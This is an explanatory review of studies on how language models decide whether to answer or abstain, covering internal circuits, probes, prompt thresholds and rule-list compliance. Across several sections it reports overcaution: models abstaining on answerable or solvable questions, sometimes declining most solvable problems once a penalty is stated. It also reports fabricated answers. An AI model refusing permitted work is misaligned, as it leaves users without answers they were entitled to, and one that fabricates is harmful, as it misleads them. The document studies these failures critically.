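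Before a model writes anything, it gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come first. The researchers listed 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Insufficient" and the "I" of "I don't know", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. They then defined the commit-abstain margin:

Δ = (score of the best answering token) − (score of the best abstaining token)

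A margin of zero or more means that the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did.

The margin can also be split into contributions from different parts of the model. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes the information at each position. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes its final scores. This gives

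Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

where v_k is the contribution of component k, positive if it favours answering and negative if it favours abstaining, and κ collects the remaining terms.

To find the components that matter, the researchers attached a gate to each candidate that could scale its output between 0 and 1. Without changing the model itself, they adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued in two separate runs, one with pressure to open every gate and one with pressure to close every gate. Gates on irrelevant components followed the pressure. The researchers called a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. These components form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's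 heads and MLPs.

The margin ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The rate ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. But Qwen also leaned towards abstaining on 45% of the questions it could have answered from the information available.

The running total across layers moved towards answering through the first 80% of the model's depth, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. When the model correctly abstained, the total then dropped sharply below zero. When it wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the depth and fell too late to change the outcome.

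In one case, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The MLP in layer 19 added 8.27 to the margin. The MLPs in layers 21 and 27 subtracted 2.29 and 2.73, but the final margin was 7.94, and the model answered "Yes".

The example also shows a weakness in the 27% figure. The dataset labels the question unanswerable because it concerns an open research problem, but "yes" is a reasonable reply and hardly a fabrication. The study's other worked example has a similar problem. The model was asked whose key figures returned to the Scottish Parliament, although the passage says that many of Labour's did not. Its reply that Labour's key figures did not return partly corrects the false premise but still counts as a mistake.

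The names of the two types of component can also mislead. Each component is classified by whether it adds more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, so one that favours answering everywhere can still count as "abstention-promoting". Removing the "commitment-promoting" components switched 31.7% of responses from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, the opposite of what the name suggests. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components help the model tell answerable and unanswerable questions apart. The layer-by-layer totals don't depend on the names, so they are better evidence for early commitment and late correction.

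The model nevertheless contains much of the information needed to decide when to abstain. The researchers trained a small separate classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components to decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and it reduced wrong abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. An existing detector that uses the model's full internal activity reached about 79%, so the useful information is not confined to the circuit. The classifier also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two datasets it had not seen in training.

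### Knowing that a problem is unsolvable and saying so

If a model already has this information, a prompt could work by changing how the model uses it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) studied this with 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which lacked necessary information or contained a contradiction. In one variant, a licence plate must have two different letters that are also the same. Llama 3.1 8B ignored the contradiction and answered that 1,170 plates were possible.

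The researchers trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity. The "knowledge" probe predicts whether a problem is solvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicts whether the model's response treats it as solvable. For the licence plates, the knowledge probe indicated that the problem was unsolvable, while the verbalization probe indicated that the model would treat it as solvable. Across seven open models, the knowledge probe had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.87 and the verbalization probe 0.83 to 0.94. The two probes relied on different but overlapping directions in the activity.

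Each model received the problems under four prompt conditions:

- **Standard:** solve the problem step by step.
- **Aware:** solve it, or state that it is unsolvable in a given format.
- **Biased:** the same as "aware", with the added statement that the problem is very likely unsolvable.
- **Conditioned:** the same as "biased", with the likely reason, either a contradiction or missing information. Only the unsolvable problems had this version.

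Stronger hints made the models identify more of the unsolvable problems, and the models still rarely abstained on solvable ones. The table shows how often, on unsolvable problems, only one of the two probes changed its prediction from the one it made under the standard prompt.

| Model | Aware: verbalization only | Aware: knowledge only | Biased: verbalization only | Biased: knowledge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
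| Gemma 4 31B | 34.6% | 6.6% | 55.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 31.0% | 11.7% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 23.0% | 10.6% | 27.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 17.6% | 35.8% | 13.3% |

Xiros and colleagues conclude that prompts mainly change models' output about whether a problem is solvable and have less effect on their internal representations. If so, an instruction to admit ignorance can help a model express uncertainty it already represents internally, but would do little if that uncertainty is absent.

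However, the study's design made part of this result likely in advance. Whether a problem is solvable doesn't depend on the prompt, and the researchers trained the knowledge probe on all the prompts together, so it learned to give the same prediction under each. The correct label for the verbalization probe, by contrast, changes whenever a prompt changes the response. "Knowledge" here also means what a trained classifier can extract, which may be more than the model uses.

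Steering gave mixed evidence on that last point. In Qwen3 4B, adding the directions on every problem raised abstention on solvable problems from about 1% to as much as 60–80%. Adding them only when the knowledge probe indicated an unsolvable problem avoided most of this increase and still raised correct abstentions. In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering changed the internal activity as intended but had no detectable effect on abstention. So in those two models, the probes can detect information that, as far as this test shows, does not control whether the models abstain.

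### From confidence to abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested more directly whether models use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain. The researchers converted SimpleQA questions into multiple choice with four options. In the first phase, models had to answer, and the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. In the second phase, they added a fifth option, to abstain, and advised the model in the prompt to "be safe" if no answer was clearly correct.

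For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, confidence in the first phase predicted abstention in the second much better than the difficulty of the question did. When its confidence was about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. But confidence alone explained only a modest part of the variation in abstention, and the model often abstained on questions it had answered correctly in the first phase. Right answers fell from 63.7 to 30.0 per 100 questions, and wrong ones fell from 36.3 to 13.4. The model therefore lost about 34 right answers to avoid about 23 errors, which is worthwhile only if avoiding one error is worth more than about 1.5 right answers.

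In the third phase, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They compared its average activity on 25 questions where its confidence in an answer far exceeded its confidence in abstaining with that on 25 questions where the gap was small, and used the difference as a steering direction. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. Steering it towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering it towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

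This shows that the direction affects abstention, but it may not represent confidence alone. It could also contain a preference for or against the abstention option, because the researchers chose the questions partly by how strongly the model favoured that option. Gemma's confidence was also a poor guide to whether it was right, with an AUROC of 0.62. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 53.7% when it abstained least to 59.2% when it abstained most, even though it then declined two-thirds of the questions.

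In the fourth phase, the researchers told models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold T, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, so the models did respond to the instruction, but GPT-4o applied it inaccurately. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

T₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

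with both in percentage points. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have T₅₀ equal to its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's was only about 46%, so with a threshold of 60% it would usually have abstained when it should have answered. At 60% confidence, the formula gives about 10%.

This is the opposite of the excessive guessing that Kalai and colleagues found when they stated penalties in the prompt. The difference may come partly from the test, which offered abstention as a numbered option and described it as asking an all-knowing model for advice. Wording also affected Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80% when given GPT-4o's prompt. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Results from one wording are therefore weak evidence of how well a model follows thresholds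 in general.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the output probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they improved predictions of when a model would abstain, in all four models tested. Abstention seems to depend on more than one internal signal, and the one with the most influence may not be the most accurate.

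These results are consistent with both explanations of why models guess. The incentive explanation requires models to have some information that training could teach them to use, and they do. But Gemma's weak confidence signal shows that a model can also misjudge its chances of being right.

### From small open models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used open models because researchers can read and change their internal activity. Outside researchers usually can't do this with the leading commercial systems. Kumaran and colleagues could study only GPT-4o's outputs, and Anthropic's circuit study covered one of its own smaller models from 2024. None of these studies shows that the largest current models use the same components.

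Experiments on small models can show that a mechanism is possible and that changing it alters the response. Neither result establishes that a model normally relies on that mechanism. A probe may detect information that the model doesn't use, as the steering results for Llama and Gemma suggest. A strong intervention can also cause abstention through a mechanism the model rarely uses otherwise.

These findings may not hold for large commercial models. Nguyen and colleagues also located the circuit in two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and their classifier again improved decisions on unseen datasets, by an average of 6.3 points, but those models are still small by commercial standards. Small models also differ from one another. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

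Another difference is that many current systems write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, whereas the commit-abstain margin measures a model's leaning before its first word. In the reasoning models that Xiros and colleagues tested, the knowledge probe could detect unsolvable problems from early in the reasoning, but the signal for the stated verdict grew stronger as the reasoning continued. A frontier model may therefore have many more chances to correct an early leaning towards an answer, or to abandon a justified doubt.

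The two studies of unanswerable questions also leave out questions that have a correct answer the model may not know, such as Adam Kalai's birthday. These are common, and they differ from contradictory maths problems, which nobody can solve. A model could learn to recognise missing information in a problem and still fail to notice a gap in its own memory. The research on familiar names comes closer to this case, but the signal there often reflects whether the model recognises the person, rather than whether it knows the fact the user wants.

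## What an instruction to admit ignorance changes

An instruction to admit ignorance can give a model permission to abstain and can also set a threshold for when to do so. "If you don't know, say so" only gives permission. "Answer only if you are at least 90% sure" also sets a threshold, which works only if the model compares it with a reasonable estimate of its own chance of being right. The Reality Filter mostly gives permission, since it doesn't specify how much doubt should trigger its stock sentences. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, permission often changed how much models abstained, while the effect of stating a threshold varied widely between studies.

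### Permission to abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix ordinary questions with ones a model should not answer directly. Those questions may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on recent events, ask for an opinion or leave out necessary information. For example, a question might ask for a dog's dose of a drug prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. The researchers also made new unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems, which left questions such as "How many bolts in total does it take?"

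The researchers counted a reply as an abstention if it admitted a lack of knowledge, asked for clarification or pointed out a false premise. They used Llama 3.1 8B to classify the replies, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. They also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, which was close to 100% on most datasets.

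Average recall ranged from 43% to 71%. Larger models were not reliably better. Llama 3.1 reached 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. The type of question mattered more. Models were nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never abstained on medical questions with the patient's details removed.

Training models to reason at length seemed to make them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for its reasoning version, DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B to 43% for its reasoning version, s1.1. The 24% drop that the study reports is the average of these two differences in percentage points. When s1.1 received the question about bolts, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed more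 context. It then referred to a nonexistent earlier conversation about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

Two pairs of models are a small basis for a general conclusion, and the drop may look larger than it is because of how the test was run. The researchers cut off the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and, for s1.1, added the words "Final Answer:", which make an answer more likely. The reasoning about bolts breaks off mid-sentence. Other comparisons show much smaller differences. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, against 69% for GPT-4o. In the open Tülu 3 family, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered recall by only one or two points.

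Kirichenko and colleagues then tried a long system prompt that told models to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. Recall rose in both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant loss of precision. This is good evidence that instructions help, but the prompt described many of the situations in the test. Someone writing a general rule for a chatbot cannot anticipate the difficult questions that well.

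Precision can also stay the same when over-abstention increases. Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and a model abstains on 60 of the unanswerable ones and 5 of the answerable ones. If a prompt raises these numbers to 84 and 7, precision stays at 92%, although the model wrongly abstains 40% more often.

### Permission when the text contains no answer

Many of the questions in *AbstentionBench* have a flaw that a careful reader could spot. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (De and Pavuluri, 2026) tested a case where the text is clear but lacks the information the model needs. Volunteers held one hand in cold or warm water while reading neutral sentences aloud, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks." Seven models then had to rate each speaker's pain from 1 to 10 using only a transcript.

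The researchers checked that the words gave no clue to the pain. A simple classifier trained on the transcripts detected pain no better than chance (AUROC 0.49), while the same kind of classifier trained on the sound of the voice reached 0.62. A confident rating based on these transcripts is therefore a fabrication. The models were able to read transcripts, since they correctly extracted pain ratings that speakers stated aloud at least 94% of the time.

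The most permissive prompt told the models that abstaining was "fully acceptable and often correct", and that they should abstain if the transcript contained no evidence of pain. Six models abstained on 97–100% of the neutral sentences with or without this encouragement. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the seven, abstained on 91% with the encouragement and 58% without it.

De and Pavuluri describe this as a roughly sixfold rise in fabrication, based on a score that also takes into account the model's stated confidence. That score rose from 0.025 to 0.159. The share of transcripts in which the model made up a rating rose from 9% to 42%, or nearly fivefold. Even the barest prompt, which left out the explicit advice to abstain, included a field for abstaining in the required output, so the model always had the option.

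The researchers also tried the opposite instruction, using three phrasings to tell models that a doctor needed a rating immediately and that abstaining was not an option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3 still abstained on 96–97% of the transcripts. GPT-5.2 abstained on 57% on average, ranging from 18% to 100% depending on the phrasing, and when it did give a rating, its average stated confidence was only 27%. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B often gave confident ratings, with stated confidence of at least 70% in 53% and 76% of trials, respectively. One model rated the fragment "10 inches" as a pain level of 10, with complete stated certainty.

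### The effect of one added line

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested how the wording of a prompt affects abstention on questions that do have an answer. The test used 500 short factual questions and 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), taken from three stages of their post-training. The basic prompt used the rule from the *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues, which tells the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below a threshold and gives partial credit for abstaining. Moon then varied the wording. The table shows average abstention, with a threshold of 75% wherever the prompt stated one.

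| What the prompt added to the question | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| "I don't know" if the model doesn't know, with no threshold | 55% |
| Reply only with the answer or "I abstain", with no threshold | 54% |
| The *Nature* rule | 20% |
| The *Nature* rule and a request to be brief | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| A penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer | 24% |
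| "I don't know" if below 75%, with the points for each outcome | 35% |
| The *Nature* rule and the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" produced more abstention than any version of the threshold rule that lacked this line. The line both gives the model words for abstaining and restricts the format of its reply. The request to be brief also restricted the format but lowered abstention, so giving the model the words probably caused the increase.

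These percentages depend partly on what counts as abstaining. A language model graded the replies, and it counted some as abstentions even though they never openly declined to answer. With the *Nature* rule alone, it counted 20% of replies as abstentions, but only about 13% had a phrase such as "I don't know" in their first sentence.

The extra caution also removed most of the right answers. When the models had to answer everything, they got about 47 of every 100 questions right. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50%, they answered only 7, and about 6 of those were right. The line removed nearly all of the 53 wrong answers, but also about 41 right ones. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses one, the models scored about 5 points per 100 questions with the line and −5 when they had to answer everything. A model that answered only the questions it would get right would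 have scored 47. Someone who tested the line only on questions about invented people and reports would not notice how many right answers it removed.

### Telling a model how sure it must be

A model that follows a stated threshold should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, dropping the least certain answers first. Kalai and colleagues tested this on the four large models from their consistency-check experiment. They added the scoring rule to 4,326 SimpleQA questions and set the threshold at 0%, 50%, 75% or 90%. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose.

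The next table compares the effects of stating the rule and of checking two answers for consistency. Scores are per 100 questions, with one point deducted for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

| Model | Neither | Rule stated | Check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

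Stating the rule improved every model's score by 3 to 20 points. But the check helped Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 more than the instruction did, and every model did best with both. Telling the models never to abstain raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, so it had been abstaining on some questions it could answer correctly.

The models responded to higher thresholds, but not enough. All four scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%, so they would have done better by declining every question. At the 75% threshold, for example, each model was right on less than 75% of the questions it answered.

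In *Honesty over Accuracy*, by contrast, stating a penalty for wrong answers had almost no effect. The researchers gave 11 leading models school maths problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer (1, 5, 25 or 100 points), allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points per question.

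The smaller penalties are a weaker test, because with a penalty of 1, a model that is right 90% of the time should answer nearly everything. Penalties of 25 and 100 correspond to confidence thresholds of about 96% and 99%, so a model that followed them would decline any question on which it was even slightly uncertain.

The threshold also had little effect on how often the small models in Moon's experiment abstained. With the "I abstain" line, raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, though abstention was already at 93% and had little room to rise. Without the line, abstention fell from 24% to 19%. In four other open models that abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the line, the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

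The models' decisions on individual questions were also inconsistent. A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Without the "I abstain" line, the models made at least one such reversal on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did so on 40%. Some of these reversals could be due to random variation, or the stated threshold might affect how confident a model is.

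### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model can fail to follow a threshold because it misjudges its chance of being right, or because it doesn't compare that chance with the threshold. Moon tried to separate these explanations by giving the models the probability. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, stated the chance that it was correct, and asked whether to give that answer or abstain. If the stated chance is 80%, the model should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%.

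Moon scored the results on a scale from 0, where the threshold made no difference, to 1, where the model followed the rule exactly. The 12 versions averaged 0.04. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18, so seeing a concrete answer made the models even less likely to apply the rule. Some models' output also depended on their own assessment of the answer, which means the test did not fully isolate the comparison with the threshold.

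Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better in this test, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide for themselves whether to answer a question, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made them abstain only about 3 points more often. A model may therefore be able to apply a threshold to a probability in the prompt without applying it to its own uncertainty.

### Newer models and impossible designs

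In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether 12 newer models would decline engineering problems that have no solution. Each problem described a spinning disk or a steel beam under a load. In the impossible versions, the speed would make the disk burst or the load would make the beam collapse. The models had to calculate several quantities and mark the whole problem "solved" or "cannot solve".

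| Model | Impossible beams declined (of 20) | Impossible disks declined (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |

None of these seven models wrongly declined a solvable problem. The three at the bottom of the table calculated the limits very accurately in separate questions, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain why they accepted impossible loads. In one reply, Claude Opus 5 stated that the load was beyond the point of collapse, gave a value for the bending moment that would remain after unloading, and marked the problem "solved".

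The beam problems were also flawed because they didn't specify which of two steel sections set the limit at the middle support. Most of the impossible beams become possible if the stronger section sets it. But six were impossible under either reading, and each of the bottom three models failed to decline at least five of those six.

Yang and Wang then told the models that wrong answers would be penalized. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 9 and "cannot solve" earned 0, so the models should answer only if they were more than 90% sure. Claude Opus 4.8 declined all 18 impossible disk problems, up from 5, and Claude Opus 5 declined all 18, up from 9. Neither declined a solvable disk problem. After correction for the number of comparisons, the increase was statistically significant for Opus 4.8 but not for Opus 5. Claude Haiku 5.5, however, declined 16 of the 20 solvable beam problems,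 up from none.

The study used only one penalty, so it doesn't show whether these models follow thresholds. They may have responded to the reminder that they could decline, as Moon's small models did, and not to the number of points.

The condition for declining also mattered. The original prompt asked for "cannot solve" if the model could not give a valid answer, and Claude Opus 5 declined 3 of the 20 impossible beams. When Yang and Wang changed the prompt to ask for "cannot solve" if any single quantity had no valid value, it declined 10. It declined 14 when it could give each quantity its own status, but this further gain did not appear consistently on new designs.

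Three of the four quantities in a beam problem have correct values even if the beam would collapse, and answering "cannot solve" discards them all. Claude Opus 5 declined 14 of 20 impossible beams when the prompt requested none of these valid quantities and 18 of 20 when it requested all three. This is the opposite of what we would expect if losing valid answers made the model less likely to decline.

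Asking a simpler question produced the clearest improvement. Yang and Wang gave Claude Opus 5 another 40 impossible designs, and it accepted 21 when it had to give a full answer. When they asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and accepted all 40 possible ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash also rejected every impossible beam when asked this way. A user who suspects a request is impossible could therefore first ask whether it can be done, in a separate message, instead of adding a general rule about honesty to the main request.

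### Why the results conflict

Wording greatly affects how often models abstain, but it doesn't fully explain the conflict over thresholds. In Moon's experiment, different wordings of the same 75% rule led to abstention rates of 10% to 35%, even without the "I abstain" line. Yet a small comparison by Kalai and colleagues suggested that performance is similar whether the rule is described as a penalty for errors or a reward for abstaining. A lack of permission also can't explain the near-zero abstention in *Honesty over Accuracy*, because those prompts allowed the models to abstain.

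To check whether the type of question was responsible, Moon used the *Nature* rule on 200 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA, so that the task and wording nearly matched those in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. The four fully trained small models again had negative scores at 75% and 90%, but unlike the large models, none abstained detectably more at the higher threshold. The difference between the two studies therefore probably comes from the models, although a test of 200 questions could miss a small increase in abstention.

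A more plausible reason the two studies of large models conflict is that they asked different types of question. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, and the large models got only 37–71% right without extra instructions, so they had many doubtful answers to withhold. In a maths problem, a model may make a mistake without any sign that something is wrong. It would then answer even under a severe penalty because it was overconfident, rather than because it ignored the penalty.

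This explanation works less well for the graduate-level science questions in *Honesty over Accuracy*, which are hard enough to leave models in doubt. The list of options in these multiple-choice questions may encourage a model to pick one, but multiple choice doesn't always have this effect. GPT-4o abstained too readily in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, where abstaining was one of the numbered options. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), one of the earlier studies that Moon reviews, leading models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew.

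Model age doesn't explain the pattern either. GPT-4o, from 2024, abstained too much, while several 2025 models hardly abstained. In the engineering study, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 responded very differently to the same penalty, although both are recent models from the same company. A proper test would give the same large models both factual and mathematical questions, with identical wording and several thresholds, which none of these studies did.

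### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply a threshold reliably, a developer can have an ordinary program do it. Moon first made the small models answer every question. In a new chat, each model judged whether its answer was true or false, as in the early experiments by Kadavath and colleagues. Moon used questions with known answers to convert the probability each model gave to "true" into an estimated chance of being right, and kept an answer only if this estimate was above the threshold.

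This made the program keep fewer answers as the threshold rose, as it should. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, it kept answers to 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were right. Per 100 questions, the program gave about 33 right and 13 wrong answers at the lowest threshold, while the prompt with the "I abstain" line gave about 6 right and 1 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the program scored about 20 and the prompt about 5.

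The two methods scored about the same at a threshold of 75%, and the program had only a small advantage at 90%. The program also needed example questions similar to the ones it would later be used on. When Moon set up the conversion with general trivia and then used it on a dataset that includes many obscure subjects, the program kept too many answers. At a threshold of 75%, it kept 29% of the answers and scored worse than if it had declined every question. A developer whose users ask about many different subjects could easily have this problem.

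### Whether prompts can override training

Prompts can greatly change how often a trained model abstains. The abstract of *Honesty over Accuracy* suggests that "prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over no answer," which is false as a general claim. Moon's added line raised abstention from 20% to 91% in models whose training had left them answering most questions. A stated penalty made Claude Opus 4.8 decline every impossible disk. In the SimpleQA test by Kalai and colleagues, an instruction to guess cut GPT-5-mini's abstention rate from 63% to 1.5%.

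The evidence suggests that instructions can easily change how willing a model is to abstain, but are much less reliable at controlling how sure it must be before it answers. A user who writes "answer only if you are 95% sure" may get a more cautious chatbot, but its answers won't necessarily be right 95% of the time.

The prompting experiment in *Honesty over Accuracy* also can't establish that training caused the failure, because it didn't compare copies of a model with different training. Studies that made such comparisons found mixed results. Reasoning training lowered recall in the two pairs of models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested. In the four model families that Moon tested, training on preferences between responses raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 percentage points, but also improved the models' scores under the stated rule.

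Training can also make a model abstain when the prompt pushes it to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3 nearly always declined to rate pain, even when the prompt ruled out declining. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all 20 impossible beams under the prompt that had led Opus 4.8 to decline none. How much an instruction adds therefore depends on what the model does without it. In the pain experiment, explicit permission to abstain made almost no difference to six of the seven models, because they were already abstaining.

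## Long rule lists and labels for speculation

Moon and the other researchers mostly tested one instruction at a time, whereas the Reality Filter has ten rules. A model can follow each rule when given it alone and still break some when given the whole list. Also, even if a model labels speculation as instructed, the labels help the reader only if they mark the claims most likely to be false.

### How many rules a model can follow

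In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of the words when given all 500, and models tended to favour words near the start of the list. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated the test, called IFScale, in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize made the list longer. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of them at 5,000.

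Including a word is an easy rule, because a model can do it once and move on. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, used 36 types of rule that a program can check, such as avoiding a letter, writing exactly three paragraphs or using no word longer than eight letters. She gave 15 models between 1 and 12 of these rules at once. With k rules, the average share that models obeyed was close to

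72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so each extra rule made the others slightly less reliable. With eight rules, models obeyed 41% of them on average, but obeyed all eight in only 5.7% of replies. GPT-5.5 did best, yet even this model, which could include thousands of words for Arize, obeyed the full list less than half the time once it had seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models reached that point at three rules or fewer.

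The steep fall comes mostly from multiplying the chances of obeying each rule. Vasileva found that breaking one rule made a model only slightly more likely to break another. If failures are independent, a model that obeys each of ten rules 90% of the time obeys all ten in only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its replies. Asking models to plan first did not help. Letting them correct their reply, or taking the best of five attempts, allowed them to handle only one or two more rules.

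But a user of the Reality Filter doesn't need perfect compliance. A reply that paraphrases the user's words but invents nothing breaks a minor rule while keeping the important one, so the type of rule broken matters more than the total. In Vasileva's test, adding other rules barely reduced compliance with rules that a model could satisfy with a single choice. Compliance fell most for rules it had to keep track of throughout the reply. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports an extreme example from programming. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 kept to a maximum line length 99% and 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% and 2% of the time when there were five others.

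By analogy, a long list of rules should reduce compliance with "say 'I don't know'" less than with "label every inference", because the first requires one decision per question and the second applies to every sentence. This is a guess, since these tests contained no rules about honesty.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, most of them about words to include or avoid. The share of essays that followed every rule was 59–94% with 10 rules, 9–31% with 40, and at most 2% with 80. The layout of the list seems to matter little, since bullet points, plain text, prose and tables did not rank in any consistent order. At 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth.

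### Rules in long conversations

Custom instructions are meant to last for a whole conversation, but chatbots follow them less reliably as the conversation grows. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations using style and format rules that real users had given chatbots. With a single rule in the first message, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. With three rules from the start, it fell by 38%, and when the user introduced the three one at a time, it fell by 63%.

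Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11 models, lost at most 12% with a single rule, but 40% when rules accumulated. The other ten were open models, so the averages probably overstate the problem for users of the leading commercial systems. Still, accumulating rules worked worst in this test, and users do the same when they add a rule each time the chatbot makes a mistake.

Replacing an old rule with a new one restored accuracy to its initial level, although accuracy then declined faster. Repeating rules also helps. Kutomanov's review in *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models answered questions about images while the user gradually added rules about the form of the answers. Compliance fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. When the researchers repeated all the rules at the end of the input, compliance rose by 22 percentage points on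 average, so part of the models' difficulty was finding rules scattered through the conversation. This gives some support to AI Signal's advice to paste the rules in again when they stop working, but only for rules about form.

### Whether long lists cause fabrication

A long list of rules might also make a model invent more facts, for example by leaving it less able to check what it writes. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) cites Eliav for the statement that instruction load alone has not been observed to produce fabrication. That is literally true, but Eliav's experiment on rule lists checked only whether essays obeyed the rules and did not measure fabrication.

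The fabrication result comes from a separate experiment that varied the length of a document. Eliav generated descriptions of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, gave models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of this text, and asked for facts it did not contain. None of the 5,760 replies contained an invented fact. This is a good result for questions about a supplied document, but it may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse when the document is long. Near the maximum length they could handle, models often refused another type of question, in which the user stated a false fact that the document could correct. Claude Haiku refused none of these at 2,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000.

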